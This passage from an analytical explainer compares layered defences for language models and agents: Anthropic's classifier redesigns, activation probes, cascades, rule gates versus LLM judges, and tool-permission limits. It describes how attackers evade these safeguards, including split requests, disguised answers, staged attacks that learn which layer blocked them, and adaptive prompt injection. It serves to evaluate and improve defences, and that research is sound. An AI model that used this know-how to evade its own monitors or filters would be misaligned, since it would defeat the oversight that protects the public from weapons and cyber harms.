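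The filter study by Xin and colleagues suggests that mixing the two kinds could help. One of its six filters, GradSafe, feeds the prompt to a Llama-2 model and examines the gradients, which show how the model's weights would have to change to make it comply. Another, InjecGuard, is a small text classifier. On attacks against GPT-4o, InjecGuard caught every prompt with a request hidden in a coding task, and GradSafe caught none. On conversations that escalated gradually, GradSafe caught 97% of the requests and InjecGuard 46%. Together, they would have missed at most 3% of either attack and flagged 12% to 18% of benign prompts. But Xin and colleagues tested each filter separately, and only on attacks that had not been developed to evade either one.

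## What goes wrong when each filter sees only its own stage?

Filtering both the request and the answer catches some attacks that a single filter would miss. But if one filter reads only the request and the other reads only the answer, an attacker can make each text look harmless even though together they tell the user how to do something dangerous. Anthropic found this weakness in its own classifiers, redesigned them in several steps and published test results for each version.

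Anthropic's original design, introduced in 2025 as Constitutional Classifiers, protected Claude with two guard models. One classified the request, and the other read the answer as Claude wrote it and could stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allowed help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly.

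According to Anthropic, these classifiers lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and caused Claude to refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. When the company offered bounties for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

### Harm that neither text shows

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through harmless material for the target model to put together. The input classifier finds nothing to block because no single passage is harmful. In output obfuscation, the attacker has the model disguise its answer with metaphors or harmless code names, which sometimes make sense only when read with the request.

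Used alone, each method defeats only one filter. The output classifier can catch a plain answer to a split request, and the input classifier can catch a plain request for a disguised answer. Because each filter can catch what the other misses, a test that used only these prompts could give a failure correlation (φ) of zero or below. An attacker who combines the methods in one prompt can get past both filters.

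The filters fail together here because each lacks information that the other has, so training them separately or buying them from different vendors would not help. Making them more capable helps only up to a point. In the extreme case, the request sets up a random secret code and the model answers in it, so no output filter could recognize the harm from the answer alone. Real attacks are much less extreme. The researchers note that a reader can decode many disguises without the request, so a better output classifier might catch those.

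Disguises also make the answers an attacker gets less accurate. Claude Opus 4 was tested on the graduate-level science questions of the GPQA Diamond benchmark, using two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore preserved about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about 15%. The hardest disguises for an output filter are those that can be understood only by seeing the request. Neither attack used one, so their effect on accuracy remains unknown.

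### Reading the answer with its request

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier. It reads the request first, then checks the answer in the context of that request, one batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes. It can also catch a split request it missed at first, because the target model often reassembles the pieces in its answer. The researchers found that their existing input classifier could work this way without special training, so they gave it the answer as well and dropped the output classifier.

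The two designs were compared by red-teaming, paying people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants looked for a single strategy that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high for detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

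Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000, so the exchange classifier's rate per query was less than half the older system's. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates. One of the exchange classifier's two vulnerabilities also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

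These results favor the exchange classifier, but they rest on only fifteen vulnerabilities. If both systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still account for two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time, given its share of the queries. The systems also guarded different target models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the older system and Claude Opus 4 in the newer one. The researchers doubt that this matters much, because the 2025 work found that the classifiers largely determine the whole system's robustness.

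The exchange classifier was also a larger model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the old output classifier was a small internal model. The larger model made the new system about 50% more expensive to run, and some of the improvement may come from its greater capability instead of the added context. Testing an output-only classifier built on Haiku would have separated the two effects. The researchers also did not break the results down by type of attack, so the comparison cannot confirm that the exchange classifier fixed the two weaknesses that prompted it.

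### Escalating instead of blocking

To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one, an arrangement called a cascade. The small classifier screened everything and sent whatever it flagged to the larger one, which decided whether to block it. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run and flagged about 10% of traffic. That would be an intolerable refusal rate if every flag meant a refusal, but in a cascade a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computation.

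A cascade has the opposite strengths and weaknesses of a stack in which any layer can block. It blocks only if both classifiers flag an exchange, so false refusals become rarer and misses accumulate:

P(cascade misses) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both miss)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that the first and second classifiers would miss if each screened all the traffic. Suppose p₁ is 2% and p₂ is 5%.

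| Overlap between the misses | Either classifier can block | Both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| As large as possible | 2% | 5% |

Correlation between the stages' misses, which weakens a stack, therefore improves a cascade. Ideally, the first stage misses only attacks that the second would also miss. However much their misses overlap, the cascade misses at least as many attacks as its first stage would alone.

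Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier red-teaming. This limits how many similar attacks the second stage never sees, but gives no such assurance for new kinds of attack. In tests, red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of the five worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade using automated tools and considerable effort.

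The cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, though much of the saving came from a more efficient second-stage model. The first stage screened every exchange and used a third of a unit of compute each time. The second stage used a full unit but ran on only a tenth of exchanges, so screening made up 77% of the total. The obvious next step was to make the first stage more efficient.

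### A probe that scores every token

Anthropic replaced the small classifier with an activation probe. Unlike the simplest probes, it reads the activations from all of the target model's processing steps together and averages its scores over neighboring tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) · Σ (w · hₜ₋ₖ + b), for k from 0 to M − 1

pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ)

Here hₜ is the list of activations at token t, M is the number of tokens in the average, and w, b and σ are the same as in a simple probe. The result, pₜ, is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The researchers trained the probe with M set to 16. In live use, they replace the plain average with a running average that weights recent tokens more heavily, because it requires storing only one number.

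Averaging prevents a single odd token from stopping an answer. If one token scores +16 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is about −0.9, still on the harmless side of zero. A window that is too long would dilute real harm in the same way. In the researchers' tests, performance was best at around 16 tokens.

The training labels created another problem. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Standard training would treat that paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, and push the probe toward a useless 50% on it. The researchers therefore weighted each token's contribution to the training error by the probe's own score:

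weight at token t = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum covers all the scored tokens. τ controls how strongly the weighting favors high scores and was set to 1, so a token scoring +3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. The probe can score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer incurs a large penalty. This matches live use, where one alarm can interrupt the whole answer.

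The researchers estimate that a probe of this kind would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A separate guard model with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

The test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used for training. Each classifier's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small classifier it was meant to replace and almost as few as the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless science questions.

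### Averaging two kinds of evidence

The researchers combined the probe with the Haiku classifier by taking a weighted average of their scores, using the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set itself. Choosing weights this way would normally make the result look better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well for this pair, so the tuning explains little of its advantage over either part alone.

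Although the probe was trained to imitate the scores of another text classifier, it complemented the Haiku classifier, so it seems to have picked up different signals in the activations. But nobody wrote the attacks in this test to fool the two combined.

In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange and calls on the Haiku classifier when its score passes a threshold. The decision then depends on

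z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe and classifier scores together determine whether the system blocks an escalated exchange. If the system blocked whenever z was above zero, it would need a classifier score above 2.4 to block an exchange with a probe score of −2. An attack that lowers the probe's score, as Bailey and colleagues' attacks did, therefore makes escalation less likely and also makes a block less likely if the exchange is escalated anyway.

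### Results for the final system

Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025, and the probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage. The table compares the final system with the earlier versions. The baseline for cost is Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
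|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the first cascade. The eightfold saving is expected, because the first stage uses almost no compute and sends 5.5% of traffic to the second.

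How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38% refusal rate, but the rebuilt version of that design refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. These rates come from different periods, so small differences may reflect differences in traffic.

Over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, with 198,000 queries, found one high-risk vulnerability. At the first cascade's rate, that many queries would have produced 1.7 on average, so the result doesn't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break. It does suggest that the new system, which uses much less compute, isn't dramatically easier to break. The evidence that exchange classifiers in general help is somewhat stronger. The three systems that used them had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the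 old design, a total that low would occur by chance a little under 5% of the time. That calculation treats queries as independent and ignores changes in the questions, the bounties and the underlying models.

Anthropic reports that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The one vulnerability yielded answers to more than five of the eight, so it would count as universal under the usual definition, which requires success on most requests in a domain.

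### One judge in place of two

The exchange classifier can catch attacks that divide the harm between request and answer, but it also replaces two obstacles with one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common these divided attacks are. Suppose two separate filters each miss 10% of ordinary attacks, independently of each other, and miss every divided attack, while an exchange classifier misses 3% of both kinds. The pair lets through 1% of ordinary attacks and the exchange classifier 3%, but the exchange classifier lets through fewer attacks overall once divided attacks make up more than about 2% of the total.

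Attackers can choose which kind of attack to use, which favors the exchange classifier. But the researchers point out that it could work alongside an output-only classifier, though they tested it alone for simplicity. An exchange classifier reads everything the attacker writes, including any cover story, which could mislead it. False claims of good purpose worked well against the commercial models that Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested. An output-only classifier reads only the answer, so the request can't mislead it. Nobody has published a test of whether adding an output-only classifier to Anthropic's system would stop enough further attacks to justify its false refusals.

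The final system partly restores the second view, since the probe reads activations and the classifier reads text. But if the probe misses an attack, no other real-time classifier will catch it, however well the two complement each other on the exchanges they both score.

The software around the classifiers can also fail. Anthropic's researchers found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs could work as effective jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier can't catch text that a bug keeps it from seeing.

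Other safeguards back up the classifiers. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty program, threat intelligence and rapid response among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Its May 2025 safeguards plan already included offline classifiers more powerful than the real-time ones. The offline classifiers can find jailbreaks that the probe missed, though usually only after the fact.

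### What Anthropic deploys now

The probe and classifier that screen Claude Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks follow the same design. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks from its automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long agent tasks. Because Fable and the restricted Mythos are the same underlying model, someone who gets past Fable's safeguards gains capabilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for approved users.

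Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its classifiers this year. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That technique had prompted US export controls on the models. The figure applies to a known method and doesn't measure performance against variations designed to evade the classifier. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

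Outside testers had little success with direct attacks on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 queries, both on topics with legitimate as well as harmful uses.

Testers at a third firm, Trajectory Labs, got further in about 74 hours of trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known software vulnerabilities. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal, so in ten sessions the testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy permits, such as explanations, small utilities and tests for fixes. Six sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, a less capable model supplied the missing steps, and in three of these it assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had written.

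This is the reconstruction attack on a larger scale, with the pieces spread over several requests and two models. Anthropic argues that the risk is limited because the testers had to do a lot of manual work and the weaker model would probably have done about as well alone, though it presents the second point as an expectation, not a test result. An exchange classifier can link a request to its answer, and account monitoring can link separate conversations, but neither can detect what a user does with the pieces in another company's model.

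## Do fixed rules and model-based judges fail independently?

Language models tend to miss the same cases even when different companies made them, so a developer who wants an independent second check may do better with one that doesn't use a language model. This is practical for agents because they act through commands and tool calls, and a fixed rule can match the text of those. On prepared examples, fixed rules and model-based judges missed mostly different actions. This result is less certain for unfamiliar actions, and it doesn't cover an attacker who writes actions to get past both.

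### 174 rules and four judges

Yang tested five gates on 1,119 labeled agent actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One gate was a set of 174 rules, each pairing a text pattern with a verdict of allow, warn, block or review (which sends the action to a human). The other four were language models, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), which read the same actions and chose from the same verdicts. Nobody adapted the actions to the gates.

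Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If they failed independently, both would miss 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%, and both the rules and Opus missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

Those figures count a review as a catch, but the table counts it as a miss. The table's last column rates each pair from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence).

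| Pair | φ | Equivalent independent layers | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.33 to 0.60 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 0.08 to 0.33 |
| Rules and one judge | −0.03 to 0.05 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 0.86 to 1.10 |

Adding more judges did not compensate for leaving out the rules. All four judges together let through 19 of the 560 harmful actions, while the rules with a single judge let through between 7 and 14.

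The pattern varied less than the miss rates. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions with reviews counted as catches, but the older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 when Yang collected verdicts again with fixed model versions. In that second collection, two judges together were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

Using judges from different vendors helped little. Pairing GPT-5.5 with a Claude model was worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models. The gap may come from how the verdicts were collected, since GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older batch with no record of the model version. Yang therefore added a DeepSeek judge, with full records, on two of the three sets of actions. Pairing it with the other judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while pairing it with the rules was worth 1.83.

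Case difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the method. Yang also checked whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, explained the overlap. Disguised commands got past two judges at once less often than undisguised ones, but there were very few such joint misses.

### A better rule layer that added nothing

A gate's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it would add to a stack. Yang built the four possible stacks of three judges from a set of four, then counted the harmful actions that an added gate caught after all three judges had missed them. The fourth judge caught between 0 and 13. The rules caught between 17 and 28, although they had a higher miss rate than most of the judges.

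Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services. It cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stacks let through exactly the same actions as before. Nearly all the pack's new catches were in one set of actions, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own but still caught two or three that each trio of judges had missed.

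The pack made the rules look less independent. On the set where it had most of its effect, the rules paired with one judge fell from 1.75–2.05 equivalent layers to 1.56–1.88, without any additional joint misses. The pack had removed misses that the judges already caught, so joint misses made up a larger share of the remaining misses. A drop in the number of equivalent layers therefore doesn't always mean that a stack protects less.

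### Independence on unfamiliar actions

The rules had an advantage on two of the three sets, because their developers had tuned them on one and added a rule whenever an action in the other exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of those two sets. They missed 52.9% (46 of 87) in the third, which covered areas the default rules were not written for, such as cloud identities, databases and software supply chains.

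Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, and a developer could not tell this from φ alone.

Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets from another team. The rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence), pairs of the rules and a judge now scored only 0.43 to 0.49, though pairs of judges still scored lower, at 0.11 to 0.19. The almost complete independence in the main test was therefore partly due to its examples.

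Since rules and judges detect different things, a stack can use both and let either one block. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for self-improving agents, in which "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse." It also lists failures that no fixed rule can correct, such as a judge misranking the severity of problems.

### Counting a referral to a human

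GPT-5.5 flagged 47 of the 560 harmful actions for human review, far more than any other gate did. Five of Yang's conclusions change depending on whether those 47 count as catches.

| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its φ with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Harmful actions it added to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
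| Equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, but the last three rows are changes of degree. The first two are more serious, because GPT-5.5 looks like the most accurate and most independent judge when reviews count as catches but is ordinary on both measures when they count as misses.

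The right count depends on whether someone reviews the actions and stops the harmful ones. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so reports both counts. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), a study of payment approvals, counts an escalation as a rejection because the payment does not go through. That makes sense for a system that waits for an answer, but it leaves out the reviewer's mistakes.

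### No correlation detected, independence not established

A φ near zero in a sample doesn't prove that two layers are independent, because the sample may be too small to reveal a correlation. Yang therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out every correlation above a chosen size.

The main test used the odds ratio, which is 1 if a miss by one layer leaves the odds of a miss by the other unchanged, and 2 if it doubles them. Yang required the 90% interval for each pairing of rules and judge to lie between 0.5 and 2. Yang set these limits before collecting the new verdicts, but had already seen results from an older set.

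None of the four pairs passed with reviews counted as catches. The interval ran from 0.56 to 2.32 for the rules and Haiku, and from 0.31 to 10.02 for the rules and GPT-5.5, which missed only two actions together. Three of the pairs had too few misses to pass even with an odds ratio of exactly 1. With reviews counted as misses, the pair with Sonnet passed on its own but failed once Yang corrected for testing four pairs.

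A looser test required φ to be below 0.30. All four pairs passed it, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges with an odds ratio of about 8.5. Yang had decided in advance not to count any test that such a clearly correlated pair could pass, and discarded this one.

Yang therefore concludes only that the study detected no correlation between rules and judges, which does not establish that they fail independently. The Haiku data are still consistent with an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a joint miss rate of about 2.3% instead of the 1.4% found by multiplying the two separate miss rates.

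### What an adaptive attacker would change

An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. If attackers managed this every time and Opus's miss rate stayed the same, the rules and Opus together would miss 10.5% of attacks instead of 1.3%. Opus's miss rate might also rise, because it reads text that the attacker controls. An attacker could also imitate the seven actions in the prepared examples that both layers missed.

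A rule that compares facts is harder to evade than one that looks for suspicious text. Zanolini tested 12 small language-model monitors, each of which compared a proposed payment with one of three records: the invoice, the company's vendor record or the supplier's website. When an attack reliably got a fraudulent payment approved, it worked only on the monitors that read the tampered record. Requiring approval based on at least two records therefore helped. This rule was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, but blocked 0.9% of correct payments rather than 7.4%.

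Attackers could also get monitors to reject correct payments. Under one such attack, only monitors of a single record still approved, so no approval rule for the 12 monitors could both stop every measured fraud and let every correct payment through. For the attacks tested, Zanolini solved this by adding a rule engine that checks the payment's fields against the vendor record. Planted text cannot change the engine's result, but a forged vendor record can still make that result wrong.

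### Restricting what an agent can do

Text-matching rules and judges both have to recognize a harmful action. Another approach limits what the agent can do, so a planted instruction has less effect even if the model obeys it. This resembles the simple backup that Littlewood and Rushby had in mind, whose reliability does not depend on how often the main component fails.

The designs differ in what they restrict. Progent checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. CaMeL has one language model write a program from the user's request alone, while a second model, which cannot call tools, reads outside material. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, this prevents untrusted data from influencing which steps the agent takes. ROPE tracks where sensitive arguments came from and blocks a call if, for example, the recipient of a payment came from an untrusted document. DRIFT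 plans the permitted steps in advance, but asks a language model during the task whether a deviation is acceptable.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared these designs with filters that remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. They used the banking, Slack and travel tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark. The adaptive attacker was a language model that revised its injections over six rounds and learned only how often each one had succeeded. These are the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini:

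| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

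PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Progent, ROPE and CaMeL did no worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. DRIFT, which relies on a model's judgment while the agent works, let adaptive attacks through at more than twice the rate of fixed ones, though the rate stayed low. Some of the researchers behind the benchmark also developed ROPE, and the table gives single estimates without margins of error.

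The filters were weakest when a user left the choice of action to outside content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The adaptive attack then succeeded 54% of the time against PIGuard, compared with 17% when the request specified everything. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE showed no such difference, although only 24 of the 389 attack cases were open-ended.

CaMeL achieved its perfect result, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did undefended. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff on AgentDojo's full set of 629 attacks. None succeeded against CaMeL and 3.8% did against Progent, but the agent completed only 30% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 61% with Progent. The loss in task completion also varies with the type of task. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Ma and colleagues found that Progent cut completion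 from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE cut it only to 43.3%.

Progent also depends partly on language models. In the tests in *Progent* (2025), GPT-4o ran the agent and also wrote and updated the task-specific rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that builds defenses of this type, targeted the rule-writing model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, using a small open model for both roles. Progent lowered attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack reached only 2.6%. The researchers acknowledge that their attack may have been weak, because disguising the harmful step as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out.

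### Testing with the model already compromised

Researchers can test a restriction on an agent's tools more stringently by assuming that the attacker controls the agent completely, so the result doesn't depend on how well anyone worded an attack.

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran such a test on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that has been mathematically proven, in certain configurations, to enforce its access limits. Each agent could call only the functions it held a permission for. With a model that injected text might fool, limiting the agent to the functions its task needed lowered attack success from 48% to 7%. Task completion under attack hardly changed (46% and 43%).

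Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. With all functions available, 248 of 249 attacks succeeded. With only the necessary functions available, the kernel stopped 181 of the 248 (73%) and 67 got through. The 7% in the earlier test was therefore partly due to the model not always carrying out attacks that its permissions allowed. The permissions were also a best case, since they came from the benchmark's own solution to each task. An attacker free to choose goals that fit the permitted functions would succeed more often.

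Limiting functions one at a time misses harmful combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that remembers earlier actions and blocks prohibited combinations. Muruaga tested it by inserting the attacker's tool call directly. In all four AgentDojo domains, the success rate of attacks that send data out fell from 75–100% to zero. Destructive attacks still succeeded 4.0% of the time, down from 38.6%, and attacks that manipulate data succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 90.5%. Task completion was 8.6 points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in the other.

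*AGENTCAP* (2026) reports no successful attacks with GPT-5.4 on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks, using a separate gateway that checks a permission for each call. This is weaker evidence for the gateway than the same result with a model assumed to be compromised, because a recent model may resist many of the attacks on its own. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini resisted 93% of the fixed attacks without a defense.

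Permissions that are safe for each agent alone can be unsafe for a team. Alhindi built a five-agent accounts department and checked it against Meta's rule of thumb that an agent should not combine access to untrusted text, access to private data and the ability to change things. Each agent passed individually, but text from the email agent could reach agents that had the other two capabilities. In 7 of 40 runs, a malicious email led the team to change a supplier's bank details. When Alhindi replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted four fields from each invoice, the attack succeeded in none of 40 further runs.

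On AgentDojo, every attack that got past Alhindi's permission limits used only functions the user's task required. In about half of these attacks, an agent that needed to pay a bill sent a payment to the attacker. Stopping these payments requires a check on the payment itself, either by a judge or by a rule about where the account number came from. Yang's rules only matched text, so no one has measured how often a judge would miss the same attacks as permission limits.

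Limits on actions also don't prevent a misleading summary, because writing one requires no forbidden tool. Some tasks, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar, require the agent to act on untrusted text. In these cases, CaMeL and some similar systems ask the user to approve the action. Narisetty and colleagues warn that this lets the attacker try to deceive the user, and that people who receive too many requests tire of checking them.

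## Can one attack defeat several layers?

One attack can defeat several layers, and finding it may take far fewer tries than expected from the layers' combined miss rate. If an attacker can work on the layers one at a time, the total effort is the sum of the effort each layer takes rather than the product.

### Why attacking layers one at a time costs less

Suppose two layers fail independently and each yields to one try in 1,000. An attacker who sends complete attacks at random, and learns only whether each one worked, needs about a million tries on average to beat both at once. An attacker who can see which layer stopped a request can start with the first layer, which takes about 1,000 tries. By keeping whatever worked there, the attacker gets every further request through to the second layer, and another 1,000 tries should beat that one too. In general, the average number of tries is

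- both at once: 1/(p₁ · p₂)
- one at a time: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of tries that get past each layer. A third layer of the same strength raises the first figure to a billion and the second to 3,000.

Independence therefore gives little protection against a staged search. Beating both layers at once would take about a million tries if they failed independently, and about 10,000 if their failures had a correlation (φ) of 0.1. Beating them one at a time would take about 2,000 at most in either case.

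The calculation assumes that the attacker can tell when the first layer has failed, and that the pieces that beat the separate layers still work when combined in one request.

### A staged attack on an open pipeline

In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a staged attack on a pipeline they had built. The team came from the research organization FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Their target model was the open-weight Qwen3-14B, with one filter checking the request and another checking the answer. Each filter was Google's Gemma 2, prompted with a few worked examples.

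PAP, the strongest existing attack tested, rewrites a request using persuasion techniques. Given 40 tries per question on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful questions about weapons, it succeeded on 99% of the questions when the model had no filters. It succeeded on 84% with Llama Guard 4 as the filters, 13% with ShieldGemma, and none with Gemma 2.

STACK, short for "staged attack", combines PAP with two extra pieces of text, one to mislead the request filter and one to mislead the answer filter. Each piece works on many different questions, so the attacker pays for the search only once. The researchers tried two versions against the Gemma 2 pipeline:

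| Attacker's position | Computing used | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Sees which layer blocked each try | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 | 71% |
| Prepares the attack on a stand-in pipeline | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 | 33% |

The costs exclude the experiments needed to find good settings. The 71% comes from the best of four attacks built this way.

Even the best attack did not get back to 99%, so some protection remained. The filters stopped only a small part of what the model would have answered. Most of the loss came from the attack itself, because its extra text made the target model less likely to give a useful answer. The pieces of the attack interfered with each other, a possibility noted under the second assumption. McKenzie and colleagues had developed each piece separately and expect that a search accounting for the interference would do better.

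The stand-in for the second version used a different model, Qwen3, with a much simpler prompt. To save time, the researchers chose the best pieces of text by checking them against the target's individual filters, which a real attacker in this position could not do. They believe trying combinations on the whole pipeline would also work, but they did not test this. This version would fail against a filter that checks the answer as the model writes it, because the misleading text comes only at the end.

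The test conditions favored the defender because the filters could refuse 15% of benign requests, a rate McKenzie and colleagues call impractically high for most uses. Some of the benign requests came from a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, so the refusal rate for everyday requests may have been lower. A commercial service would still have to loosen its filters, which would let more attacks through.

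The same model filtered both requests and answers, so the experiment does not show how much a more varied pair of filters would slow the attacker. The staged attack still succeeded more than 30% of the time with other target models or with a broader set of harmful questions.

### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

The same researchers then tested two commercial systems from 2025, again attacking the layers separately. With Claude Opus 4's extended reasoning switched off, their jailbreak got harmful answers to 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons. When a language model could also rephrase the questions, the jailbreak got answers to all 100. The researchers also got GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, to answer harmful questions about biological weapons.

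In both systems, the researchers could tell which layer had blocked a request. Anthropic's interface disclosed it, and with GPT-5 they could infer it from the timing of the block. Neither attack used STACK in its original form. For example, PAP did not work on Claude Opus 4, and the researchers found a partial weakness in the model's request filter by hand before an automated search turned it into a reliable bypass. The search could not have started from scratch because the filter blocked every early attempt, so there was no way to tell which changes helped.

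Anthropic had approved the tests, and the researchers say the volume of harmful queries would otherwise have got their account banned. OpenAI's slower monitoring flagged the GPT-5 conversation, but only after the user had received a complete answer. Both companies acknowledged that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses.

### Attacks on a guard and a model together

Attacking a guard through the model it protects is an older idea. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) studied systems in which a guard model reads only the answer. Its attack gets the target model to include text in its answer that misleads the guard. On Vicuna-33B, an optimized suffix succeeded 90% of the time without a guard and 14% or 16% with one, depending on the guard. The PRP attack raised the guarded rates to between 55% and 73%. In another test, it succeeded 80% of the time on a Llama 2 model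 guarded by GPT-3.5, although the researchers had optimized it against neither model.

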